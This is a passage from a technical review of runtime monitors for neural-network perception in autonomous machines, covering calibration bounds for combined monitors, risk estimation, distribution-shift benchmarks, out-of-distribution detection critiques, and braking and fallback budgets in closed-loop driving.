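### Error bounds for the product and the average

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the largest calibration gaps of the two monitors, in either direction, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of their outputs. For the product, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound that, whenever it is below 1, simplifies to

$$\text{ECE} \le (1+e_1)(1+e_2) - 1 + \sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The proof requires the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. The combined confidence must also add no information about either assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor already provides, and knowing the combined confidence must not increase either monitor's variance. With gaps of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the bound is 0.14.

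For the weighted average, with $w$ for the larger of the two weights, the bound simplifies in the same way to

$$\text{ECE} \le w + 1 - (1-e_1)(1-e_2)$$

With equal weights and the same gaps of 0.05, this bound is 0.60. It can't fall below 0.5 even for perfect monitors, because if one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, the average is 0.5 but the probability that both hold is zero. A monitor that always outputs 0.5 also has an ECE of at most 0.5, so the bound is barely informative.

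The product's bound is also loose. In the Mountain Car study, the largest gaps were 0.157 and 0.322, so the bound was at least 0.53, while the measured ECE for both assumptions together was 0.087.

A separate result bounds how overconfident the product can be. If the product is $x$, each monitor's output is at least $x$, so both assumptions hold with probability at least $(x - e_1)(x - e_2)$, provided $x$ is larger than both gaps, $e_1$ and $e_2$. With perfect monitors, a product of 0.9 guarantees a probability of at least 0.81, but a product of 0.5 guarantees only 0.25. The power product therefore outputs $x^2$ instead of $x$. An average has no comparable guarantee, because an average of 0.5 can come from outputs of 1 and 0. All these bounds apply to two monitors.

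### From assumptions to safety

The combined confidence estimates whether the assumptions hold, but an engineer wants to know whether the machine will stay safe. Ruchkin and colleagues connect the two with an end-to-end bound:

$$\text{ECE for safety} \le e_{\text{model}} + e_{\text{assumptions}} + e_{\text{composition}}$$

- $e_{\text{model}}$ limits the probability that a run is safe if the model can't produce it. It is small if the model explains most safe behaviour.
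- $e_{\text{assumptions}}$ limits the probability that a run is safe if the model can produce it but the assumptions fail. It is small if broken assumptions usually lead to failure.
- $e_{\text{composition}}$ is the ECE of the combined confidence for the assumptions themselves.

In Mountain Car, 18% of runs with broken assumptions were still safe. Adding this to the product's ECE of 0.087 gives a limit of about 0.27 on the ECE for safety, which was measured at 0.129.

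The bound on overconfidence requires only that the assumptions be sufficient for safety. The CCE for safety is then no larger than the CCE for the assumptions, because the machine is safe at least as often as the assumptions hold.

A distribution shift can break each of these conditions. The model may no longer explain most safe behaviour. On a hill gentler than any in the model, the car would reach the top easily, but a monitor that noticed the mismatch would report low confidence. Broken assumptions may also stop leading to failure. Only 6% of the underwater vehicle's runs with broken assumptions stayed safe, but the vehicle had to make a sharp left turn. A jammed fin would matter much less along a straight pipeline. Both changes cause false alarms.

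A monitor calibrated on old data can become overconfident, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Suppose fins jam in a third of missions, as they did in the study, so the odds that the fin works are 2 to 1. A calibrated output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence has doubled the odds. If fins start jamming in two thirds of missions, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 2, and the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 1. The monitor still outputs 0.8, but the fin now works in only 50% of those cases. The CCE has risen to at least 0.3, and engineers would need new labelled runs to detect the change. The theorems remain true, but the errors that engineers measured beforehand no longer describe the monitor.

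### Results on two simulated machines

Ruchkin and colleagues ran Mountain Car 2,002 times and the underwater vehicle 194 times. They calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The car counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps, and the vehicle if it stayed between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety with neutral calibration ($\lambda = 0.5$).

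| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUROC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| ModelGuard alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Power product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
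| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

Every combination had a higher AUROC than either monitor alone. The gain was clear for Mountain Car, but for the vehicle the product was only slightly better than the state monitor, so ModelGuard added little. The product and power product have the same AUROC because squaring doesn't change the order of the scores. Combining didn't always improve calibration. On Mountain Car, sequential Bayes was less well calibrated than either monitor alone, perhaps because it counts overlapping evidence more than once.

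With cautious calibration ($\lambda = 0.8$), the product's CCE for the vehicle fell from 0.184 to −0.080, but its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, the CCE fell only from 0.180 to 0.176, while the ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.223. Ruchkin and colleagues traced this to ModelGuard, which became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or more. They suggest using confidence monitoring as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

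These results show that combining monitors can help when the test data resemble the calibration data. The experiments didn't include a shift between the two, and neither machine used images, so no monitor checked a perception network.

### Assumptions about the perception network

The missing perception monitor reflects a wider gap in how researchers state their assumptions. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance, and found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often vague and those about neural networks were rarely explicit. CoCo can't monitor an assumption nobody has written down, and if the written assumptions aren't sufficient for safety, the bound on overconfidence no longer applies. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers describe and test the limits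 of sensing and perception.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute an assumption about perception from models of the controller and the machine's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. They first check that the machine would be safe with perfect perception. An algorithm then works backward from unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates would keep the machine safe. The result is the weakest assumption, which rules out no more than safety requires.

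The full version compares estimates with true states, which the machine usually doesn't have, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a version that uses only the estimates. It rejects a sequence of estimates if any true state still possible at that point could lead to danger. For example, if a taxiing aircraft might already be near the left edge of the runway, the monitor would reject an estimate that makes the controller steer further left.

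This monitor doesn't compare images with the training data, so its output isn't invalidated just because fog makes the images unfamiliar. It still depends on the models of the controller and the motion, and it is stricter than the full version because it has to allow for every possible true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimate how often it would intervene using error frequencies measured on the perception network, which can change after a shift.

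Recent monitors could supply the probability that CoCo needs. The validity score of Peper and colleagues estimates whether perception error rates lie within the ranges a proof assumes, although it requires labelled data. The betting monitor of Kurečka and colleagues can test such ranges as data arrive, but its wealth isn't a probability, so engineers would have to calibrate it before combining it with other monitors.

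### ReSonAte: learning risk from simulated failures

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates accident risk without relying on a safety proof. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which shows how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers might stop it. In the paper's driving example, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles. The camera-based controller is meant to slow the car in time. If it doesn't, radar-based emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision.

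The collision rate is the threat rate multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails. Suppose the car meets one threat a minute, the controller handles 80% of them, and emergency braking prevents 70% of the remaining collisions. The rate is then 1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 collisions a minute, and the probability of at least one collision in a minute is $1 - e^{-0.06}$, or 5.8%. If glare reduces the controller's success rate to 40%, the probability rises to 16.5%.

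To learn how conditions affect a barrier, Hartsell and colleagues run simulations with only one kind of threat. If the barrier fails in $k$ of $n$ scenes with a given condition, they estimate its success probability as

$$P(b \mid s) = 1 - \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If the controller fails in 20 of 50 scenes with a blurred camera, its estimated probability of success in that condition is 60%. Detectors on each of three cameras identify blur and blockage, and a separate monitor identifies unfamiliar images by combining a variational autoencoder with a power martingale. A fitted curve converts the martingale's value into a probability that the controller will succeed. An unfamiliar image therefore raises the estimated risk only to the extent that such images were associated with failures in simulation.

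Combining the conditions requires strong independence assumptions. For two conditions, the simplified formula multiplies the success probabilities given each condition and divides by the overall success probability. If the overall probability is 0.80 and the probability given each condition alone is 0.95, the result is an impossible probability of 1.13. The formula also cannot account for how two faults interact.

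Across 608 simulated runs, the estimated and observed collision rates rose together, though the estimates were too high at rates above about one collision a minute. Hartsell and colleagues compared their changing estimate with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average they observed. The changing estimate raised the log-likelihood from −740.7 to −709.8, which makes the outcome of a typical run about 5% more probable. The improvement is modest, but the constant rate could be calculated only after the runs. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, while the monitors that feed it increased the time per cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds.

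*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how ReSonAte stores the learned probabilities in lookup tables to use at run time. After a shift, those tables can be wrong in the same way as CoCo's calibration. If pedestrians start wearing winter coats that the controller doesn't recognize, the estimated risk will change only if one of the monitors responds to the coats.

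CoCo requires a proof but not a full list of hazards, while ReSonAte requires a hazard analysis and enough simulated failures to estimate each barrier's reliability. Ruchkin and colleagues compare ReSonAte to their sequential Bayes function because both either learn from joint data or rely on strong independence assumptions.

### Properties that unfold over time

Some safety conditions depend on a sequence of detections. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) considers an underwater vehicle that must find its pipeline again within $d$ seconds of losing it. Once a second, a detector reports the pipeline as visible, not visible or uncertain. The monitor declares the vehicle lost if the first report is anything other than "visible" and the next $d$ reports are all "not visible".

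Let $f$ be the probability that the detector reports a pipeline when there is none, and $u$ the probability that it can't tell. If the errors are independent over time, the monitor's missed-alarm rate is

$$1 - (1-f)(1-f-u)^d$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $u = 0$, the monitor misses 47% of alarms for $d = 5$ and 96% for $d = 30$. A single false sighting cancels the alarm, so even a detector that is right 90% of the time can produce a monitor that almost never raises the alarm when it should. To keep missed alarms at 10% for $d = 30$, the detector would have to report a false pipeline only about 0.3% of the time.

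This analysis gives an average error rate before deployment, whereas CoCo estimates confidence at a particular moment. Engineers can calculate the rate from labelled detector outputs without first building the monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues tested this method on 73 simulated missions totalling 7.7 hours. The calculated rates were about as accurate as direct measurements of the monitor's errors, and more accurate when data were scarce.

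The estimates assume that errors are independent, but murky water could cause many errors in a row. In the extreme case, the detector is either right or wrong for the whole 31 seconds, and the missed-alarm rate at $d = 30$ is 10% instead of 96%. Persistent errors therefore make this monitor miss fewer alarms, but they make a monitor that counts suspicious frames raise more false alarms.

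## Reliability under distribution shift in benchmark tests

Benchmark tests measure how much less reliable confidence scores become when the data change. Researchers take a fixed set of labelled images, distort it or replace it with another, and compare how several methods respond. The outputs don't control a machine, so these tests leave out the feedback from a machine's own mistakes, but they use the same images for every method.

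### Calibration as distortion increases

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an influential early comparison. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of severity. This gave 80 altered copies of each test set. They compared methods including a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes, and an ensemble of ten networks.

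For every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. At mild levels, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. At severe levels, calibration error after temperature scaling rose sharply, while the ensemble had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error.

The table summarizes the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 altered copies. A quarter of the copies had an error at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter at or above the upper quartile.

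| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
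| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 copies, the plain network's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling lowered that figure to 18, and the ensemble to 11. An engineer who had checked temperature scaling only on familiar images would have expected a much smaller error.

Last-layer sampling is the easiest method to run between camera frames, but it helped little under distribution shift in these tests. On CIFAR-10, dropout before the last layer was slightly worse calibrated than the plain network, and on ImageNet it did about as well as temperature scaling. On newsgroup messages, it made more confident mistakes than the plain network.

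Dropout throughout the network improved calibration on both sets of images, but its predictions on ImageNet were worse overall. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it penalizes both wrong predictions and poor calibration. Lower scores are better. The median score on ImageNet was 0.754 for dropout, 0.733 for the plain network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

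Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did well merely because it was bigger. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its accuracy or calibration under medium to severe distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

The ranking was less clear on other kinds of data. For a network that predicted clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse when some of the category values were replaced with random ones. Its median ECE was 11.3%, against 9.7% for the plain network and 10.0% for the ensemble. On handwritten digits, the most robust method was variational inference, which gives each weight its own Gaussian. However, it was the least accurate method on unaltered digits and was hard to train on larger problems.

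The hardest test used DNA sequences. The network was trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria, and the test added sequences from 60 others. Among sequences classified with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Many of those sequences came from the added classes, so none of the network's possible answers was correct.

### Newer scores and large pretrained models

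Later work has produced many alternatives to the softmax score, but they are only modestly better at finding errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones computed from the logits. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score did best in every setting.

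Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a more consistent improvement with their monitor, CANARY. The softmax score doesn't respond to every change in a network's features. For example, if the logits depend on only the first of two features, images with features (2, 0) and (2, 5) get the same confidence, even if the second feature was close to zero on every training image. CANARY adds a measure of how typical this missed variation is for the predicted class.

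CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence by AUROC in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shift, spanning five networks. It did so in 382 on a measure of how well the score ranks predictions for rejection. The largest gains came on natural shifts, such as ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. Shin and Kim chose every setting using only familiar data, which makes the result more convincing. But these totals count ties as successes and don't show how large the gains were, and the developers ran the comparison themselves.

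Large pretrained models may make simple confidence scores more useful. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. *ViLU* (2025) compares ways of detecting CLIP's mistakes on 13 image datasets. A plain confidence score worked well without temperature scaling, which *ViLU* attributes to large pretrained models being better calibrated than classifiers trained for one task. Monitors trained to recognize errors did better. However, the comparison used standard datasets and did not test what happens when conditions change.

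The best evidence on how model size affects the detection of unfamiliar images comes from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They compared how well 12 models, up to a very large version of DINOv2, separated ImageNet photographs from photographs of other classes. As a yardstick, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both sets, which a real monitor can't do because it doesn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with the largest model, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best of six ordinary detection scores did worse.

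Detection improved with model size, though slowly on this difficult pair of datasets. None of these studies repeats the comparison between ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling on a large pretrained model, so it is unclear whether ensembles would still perform best.

### Object detectors on drawings and tattoos

An object detector can lose most of its accuracy while its uncertainty rises only a little. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested three detectors with three kinds of random sampling: ordinary dropout; DropBlock, which switches off neighbouring units together; and stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers at random on each pass.

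The detectors were trained and first tested on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects. The shifted images came from COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in bad weather and in several artistic forms. Accuracy is measured by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws more accurate boxes around them.

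With dropout, the mAP on ordinary COCO photographs was 0.270 for Faster R-CNN, 0.499 for YOLOv8x and 0.449 for RT-DETRx. The table shows how far accuracy and average entropy moved from their COCO values, calculated from the published figures.

| Images | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Entropy | YOLOv8x: mAP | Entropy | RT-DETRx: mAP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | −38% | +38% | −17% | +9% | −12% | +1% |
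| Paintings | −45% | +62% | −23% | +12% | −8% | +7% |
| Handmade objects | −62% | +89% | −48% | +11% | −37% | +22% |
| Cartoons | −67% | +73% | −58% | +13% | −50% | +17% |
| Sketches | −78% | +65% | −60% | +12% | −55% | +12% |
| Tattoos | −76% | +97% | −69% | +22% | −69% | +33% |

On tattoos, all three detectors lost between two thirds and three quarters of their accuracy. Entropy nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN but rose by only 22% for YOLOv8x and 33% for RT-DETRx.

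Whether a fixed threshold would catch these failures depends on how much entropy varies from image to image, but Müller and colleagues report only averages. Suppose each detector's entropy is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to 20% of its average on familiar images, both before and after the shift. A threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar images would then be 33% above the familiar average. It would catch nearly every tattoo image with Faster R-CNN, but miss about half with RT-DETRx and 71% with YOLOv8x. On sketches, it would miss about 85% with either RT-DETRx or YOLOv8x.

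A cumulative sum could still detect a small rise in entropy that lasts for many frames, but only if ordinary scene changes, such as driving from an empty road into a crowded street, don't raise it by a similar amount.

Entropy also did not track how much accuracy fell. Faster R-CNN was least accurate on sketches, but its average entropy was higher on handmade objects, where it was almost twice as accurate. An alarm threshold between those two averages would be more likely to trigger on handmade objects, the less serious shift.

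Müller and colleagues suggest that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx are overconfident. The way the researchers calculate entropy may explain part of the difference between these detectors and Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN outputs one set of probabilities that add up to 1. The other two detectors give each class a separate probability, and the researchers average the entropy over all 80 classes. If the predicted class's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while each of the other 79 stays at 0.01, the entropy of the predicted class more than doubles, from 0.47 to 1 bit, but the average rises by only 8%. A monitor that used the entropy of the predicted class alone might respond more strongly.

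The rise in entropy depended more on the detector than on the sampling method. On tattoos, entropy rose by 73% to 113% for Faster R-CNN across the three methods, and by 15% to 39% for the other two detectors. Faster R-CNN also had the worst calibration on familiar images, so choosing the best-calibrated detector would not have picked the one that responded most to the shift. The study didn't test an ensemble or an ordinary single-pass score, so it doesn't show whether sampling gave a better warning than a single pass would have.

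### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Many benchmarks score a monitor on how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should instead aim to catch wrong predictions, whether or not the image is familiar.

An invented example shows how far the two targets can diverge. A network classifies 1,000 familiar images and 200 images taken in light fog, and a monitor raises alarms as follows:

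| Images | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly | 920 | 46 |
| Familiar, classified wrongly | 80 | 4 |
| Foggy, classified correctly | 160 | 152 |
| Foggy, classified wrongly | 40 | 38 |

This monitor detects unfamiliar images well but misses most errors. It flags 190 of the 200 foggy images (95%), with false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones, but catches only 42 of the 120 errors (35%). Of its 240 alarms, 198 were for correct predictions.

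Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters on real images. They paired each of three sets of small photographs with nine shifted sets and tested two networks on each pair, which gave 54 scenarios. Some shifted sets contained new classes, and others contained brighter, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images. The rest contained deliberately crafted inputs, which can make a network confidently wrong.

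They first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using each image's known origin. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share under the other kinds of shift. Better detection of unfamiliar images therefore could not catch these errors.

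The perfect detector also rejected many correct predictions. In one example, a network was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% when the images were twice as bright, and 37.9% when they were four times as bright. If the images at twice the brightness count as out-of-distribution, a perfect detector rejects all of them, including the four in five that the network gets right; otherwise it accepts them all, including the errors. Nothing in the images marks the point where they become out-of-distribution.

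The choice of target also changed how six real monitors compared. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and raises an alarm when a new image's features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but a comparison based on unfamiliar images didn't reveal this advantage. When a simple version of it was fitted only to training images that the network classified correctly, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were right.

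For the other five monitors, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. This requires labelled images from the new conditions, which an engineer usually doesn't have, so the monitors might perform worse in use.

Tests on unfamiliar images still have value under their argument. If an image belongs to a class the network doesn't have, every prediction is wrong, so detecting the image and detecting the error are the same task. Ferreira and colleagues, whose survey Guérin co-wrote, still recommend testing a monitor on every kind of shift that a safety analysis finds likely, because its ability to catch errors may differ between them. Researchers can also keep the existing monitors and change only how they score them.

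### Can uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs at all?

Li and colleagues accept the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs but argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes lacks the information to do it reliably.

A classifier has to learn only the features that separate its own classes. In one demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A monitor that measured the distance to the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

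Even when the network has learned useful features, it may be unclear which ones the monitor should use. Distance-based detection on ImageNet improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so an engineer preparing for unknown conditions has no way to choose between them.

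A separate problem with uncertainty scores is that a network can be unsure about a familiar image. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be right. Scores based on the logits were much higher for these photographs than for other familiar ones, and separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, logit-based scores from 14 models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

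The view they oppose is common. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), for example, calls uncertainty estimation essential for models to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues examine the main remedies available to researchers who hold this view.

- **Combining scores.** Adding a feature-based score to a softmax score helped with some models and datasets but gave no consistent advantage. CANARY's results are more favourable, but its goal is to find errors.
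- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a set of unrelated images improved detection of most new classes. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on distorted versions of familiar classes, where a good answer was still possible.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like the classes it knew.
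- **Modelling the images directly.** A generative model estimates how probable an image is under the training data. A better model of familiar images didn't reliably detect unfamiliar ones better, and a modern diffusion model failed badly.

Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training data, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights, so models sampled from it always agree, even on unfamiliar images. In a small test with a Laplace approximation over the last layer, more training data made detection of such images worse.

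This argument is strong for last-layer methods, because their features usually all vary in the training data. It is weaker for the full network. In the digit experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, for example, the edge pixels are always black in training, so more training digits would never narrow the posterior for the weights on those pixels, and samples would keep disagreeing about an image with bright edges. Ensembles mostly lack this disagreement.

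Large-scale pretraining is the best-supported remedy. Li and colleagues agree that it generally improves detection, though errors remain. A model trained on many kinds of animal is more likely to learn to distinguish dogs from cats than one trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

The two criticisms also conflict in places. Li and colleagues count a high uncertainty score on a familiar but ambiguous photograph as a failure, while Guérin and colleagues would count the alarm as correct if the network had misclassified the photograph. The second standard seems more useful for a machine that has to act on the prediction. A monitor fails by either standard if it accepts unfamiliar images that the network misclassifies with confidence. Striped textures are an example, because a network trained on ImageNet gave them about the same uncertainty as familiar photographs.

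Some researchers now try to measure how unfamiliar new data is separately from how much it reduces accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns pretrained models for tables of data, uses one signal that grows when the features shift, even if accuracy doesn't fall. A second signal measures the drop in average confidence. If the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.90 on old data and gives its predictions an average of 0.70 on new data, the drop is 0.20. The paper's theory shows that this drop follows the loss of accuracy only under certain assumptions, including a limit on how far confidence can depart from the true frequencies on very unfamiliar data, which image networks break if they stay confident when they are wrong.

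### How the choice of test data affects the result

The same monitor can get very different scores on different shifts. In the fog example, suppose the 200 foggy images are replaced with 200 images of new classes, and the monitor still raises an alarm on 190 of them. Every prediction on those images is now wrong, so the monitor catches 194 of 280 errors, or 69% instead of 35%, even though it is no better at detecting unfamiliar images.

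The proportion of unfamiliar images also affects measured calibration. Grefsrud and colleagues warn that calibration measures taken over a whole test set mostly reflect the familiar data. If 990 familiar images have a gap of 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and 10 unfamiliar ones have a gap of 60, the overall ECE is at most 2.6%, which hides the large gap on the unfamiliar images. Reporting calibration separately for each condition avoids this.

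Tuning a monitor against a known shift, as D3M's developers did for some settings, makes it look better than it would be on a new shift. The outlier-trained network that Li and colleagues tested improved on most new classes of photograph but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like its training outliers.

Even without a shift, the choice of layer can greatly affect a method's results. Müller and colleagues applied DropBlock to a single layer of RT-DETRx and measured how accurate the remaining detections were as they discarded the most uncertain ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.197 with the first of the layers they adapted and 0.897 with the last. Readers could therefore learn little about two methods from a comparison that gave one a well-chosen layer and the other a poor one.

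Shin and Kim did not tune on shifted data. An engineer who needs shifted data for tuning can hold out at least one kind of shift, such as fog, until all the settings are final. The result on fog is then a fair estimate of the monitor's performance in fog, though it may not predict its performance in snow.

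## Monitors in closed-loop driving, flight and robotics

When a network steers a car, a monitor has to raise an alarm early enough to prevent a crash. Braking or handing control to a person in response to the alarm can also cause an accident.

### How steering errors build up

Suppose a network's mistakes leave a car heading 1 degree away from the direction of its lane. At 50 km/h, the car drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 3.5 seconds.

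Random errors partly cancel out from one frame to the next, but a steady error, such as one glare might cause, keeps pushing the car the same way. As the car nears the edge of the lane, the camera sees the road from an angle that was rare in training, which may make the next estimate worse. The unusual view may also raise a monitor's score, but by then there is less time to react.

Once an alarm leads to action, it becomes hard to tell whether the alarm was right. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the alarm may have been false or may have prevented a crash. Researchers can run the same scene again without the braking in a simulator, but not on a road.

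### A time budget

A car can stop before reaching a hazard at distance $D$ if

$$D \ge v\,(t_d + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_d$ the monitor's detection delay, $t_r$ the time before the brakes engage and $a$ the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of 1 second, the upper end of what Cai and Koutsoukos measured in heavy rain, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. It uses a deceleration of 6 m/s² for a dry road and 3 m/s² for a slippery one.

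| Speed | Distance during detection | Distance during reaction | Braking distance, dry | Total, dry | Total, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 21 m | 16 m | 51 m | 67 m |
| 70 km/h | 19 m | 29 m | 32 m | 80 m | 112 m |
| 100 km/h | 28 m | 42 m | 64 m | 134 m | 198 m |

If fog limits the view to 100 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h can't stop in time for an object that comes into view. The driver needs 106 metres to stop on a dry road, even if the monitor has already detected the fog and adds no delay. The alarm therefore has to slow the car before any hazard appears.

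The same budget can be written as a warning time. A car that would reach the hazard in $T$ seconds at its present speed can stop in time only if $T \ge t_r + v/(2a)$. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver needs 3.8 seconds of warning, and an automatic brake that engages in 0.2 seconds needs 2.5 seconds. A car about to drift out of its lane may need less warning, because a small steering correction could be enough.

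### The risks of the fallback

Slowing down is the simplest fallback, but a driver behind may not expect it. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ended the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. This is mildly reassuring about unnecessary braking, but the article doesn't link the braking to a perception monitor.

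A simpler controller helps only if it doesn't depend on the perception that has failed. If fog blocks the camera's view, a second controller that uses the same camera is no safer.

Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes automation complacency, in which smooth automatic driving makes people less vigilant. Its example is a Tesla that struck a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with the driver-assistance system on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

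How confident a monitor should be before it triggers a fallback depends on the risks of the fallback and of continuing. Suppose continuing with a failed perception model leads to a crash 10% of the time, and an emergency stop on a motorway does so 1% of the time. If continuing is otherwise harmless, stopping is safer once the probability that the model has failed exceeds 10%. If gentle slowing causes a crash only 0.1% of the time, slowing becomes worthwhile once that probability exceeds 1%. The car can therefore start slowing on weaker evidence than it needs for an emergency stop.

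Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a monitor to choose among graded responses like these. They add haze and blur to photographs of German road signs, at several strengths and in every combination. Haze of strength $\epsilon$ replaces each pixel $x$ with $(1-\epsilon)x + \epsilon C$, where $C$ is the colour of the haze. They measure the sign classifier's accuracy on each altered set and label the whole set with a response. The label could be normal operation if accuracy is above 90%, or an emergency stop if it is below 20%. They then train a second network to predict the label from an image.

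Because each label describes a whole set of images, the second network may still recommend normal operation for an individual image that the classifier gets wrong. It was also trained only on haze and blur, so it may not respond to a new kind of sign.

Another approach builds caution into the choice of route. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement among sampled driving models to detect unfamiliar scenes and plan cautiously. One cautious rule is to have every model score each possible plan, then choose the plan whose lowest score is highest:

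| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Slow down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, the car would keep its speed if it chose plans by their average score, but it would slow down if it chose by their lowest score. Choosing by the lowest score requires no alarm threshold and has little downside when the models agree, but it doesn't protect the car if all the models give the same bad plan a high score.

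### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

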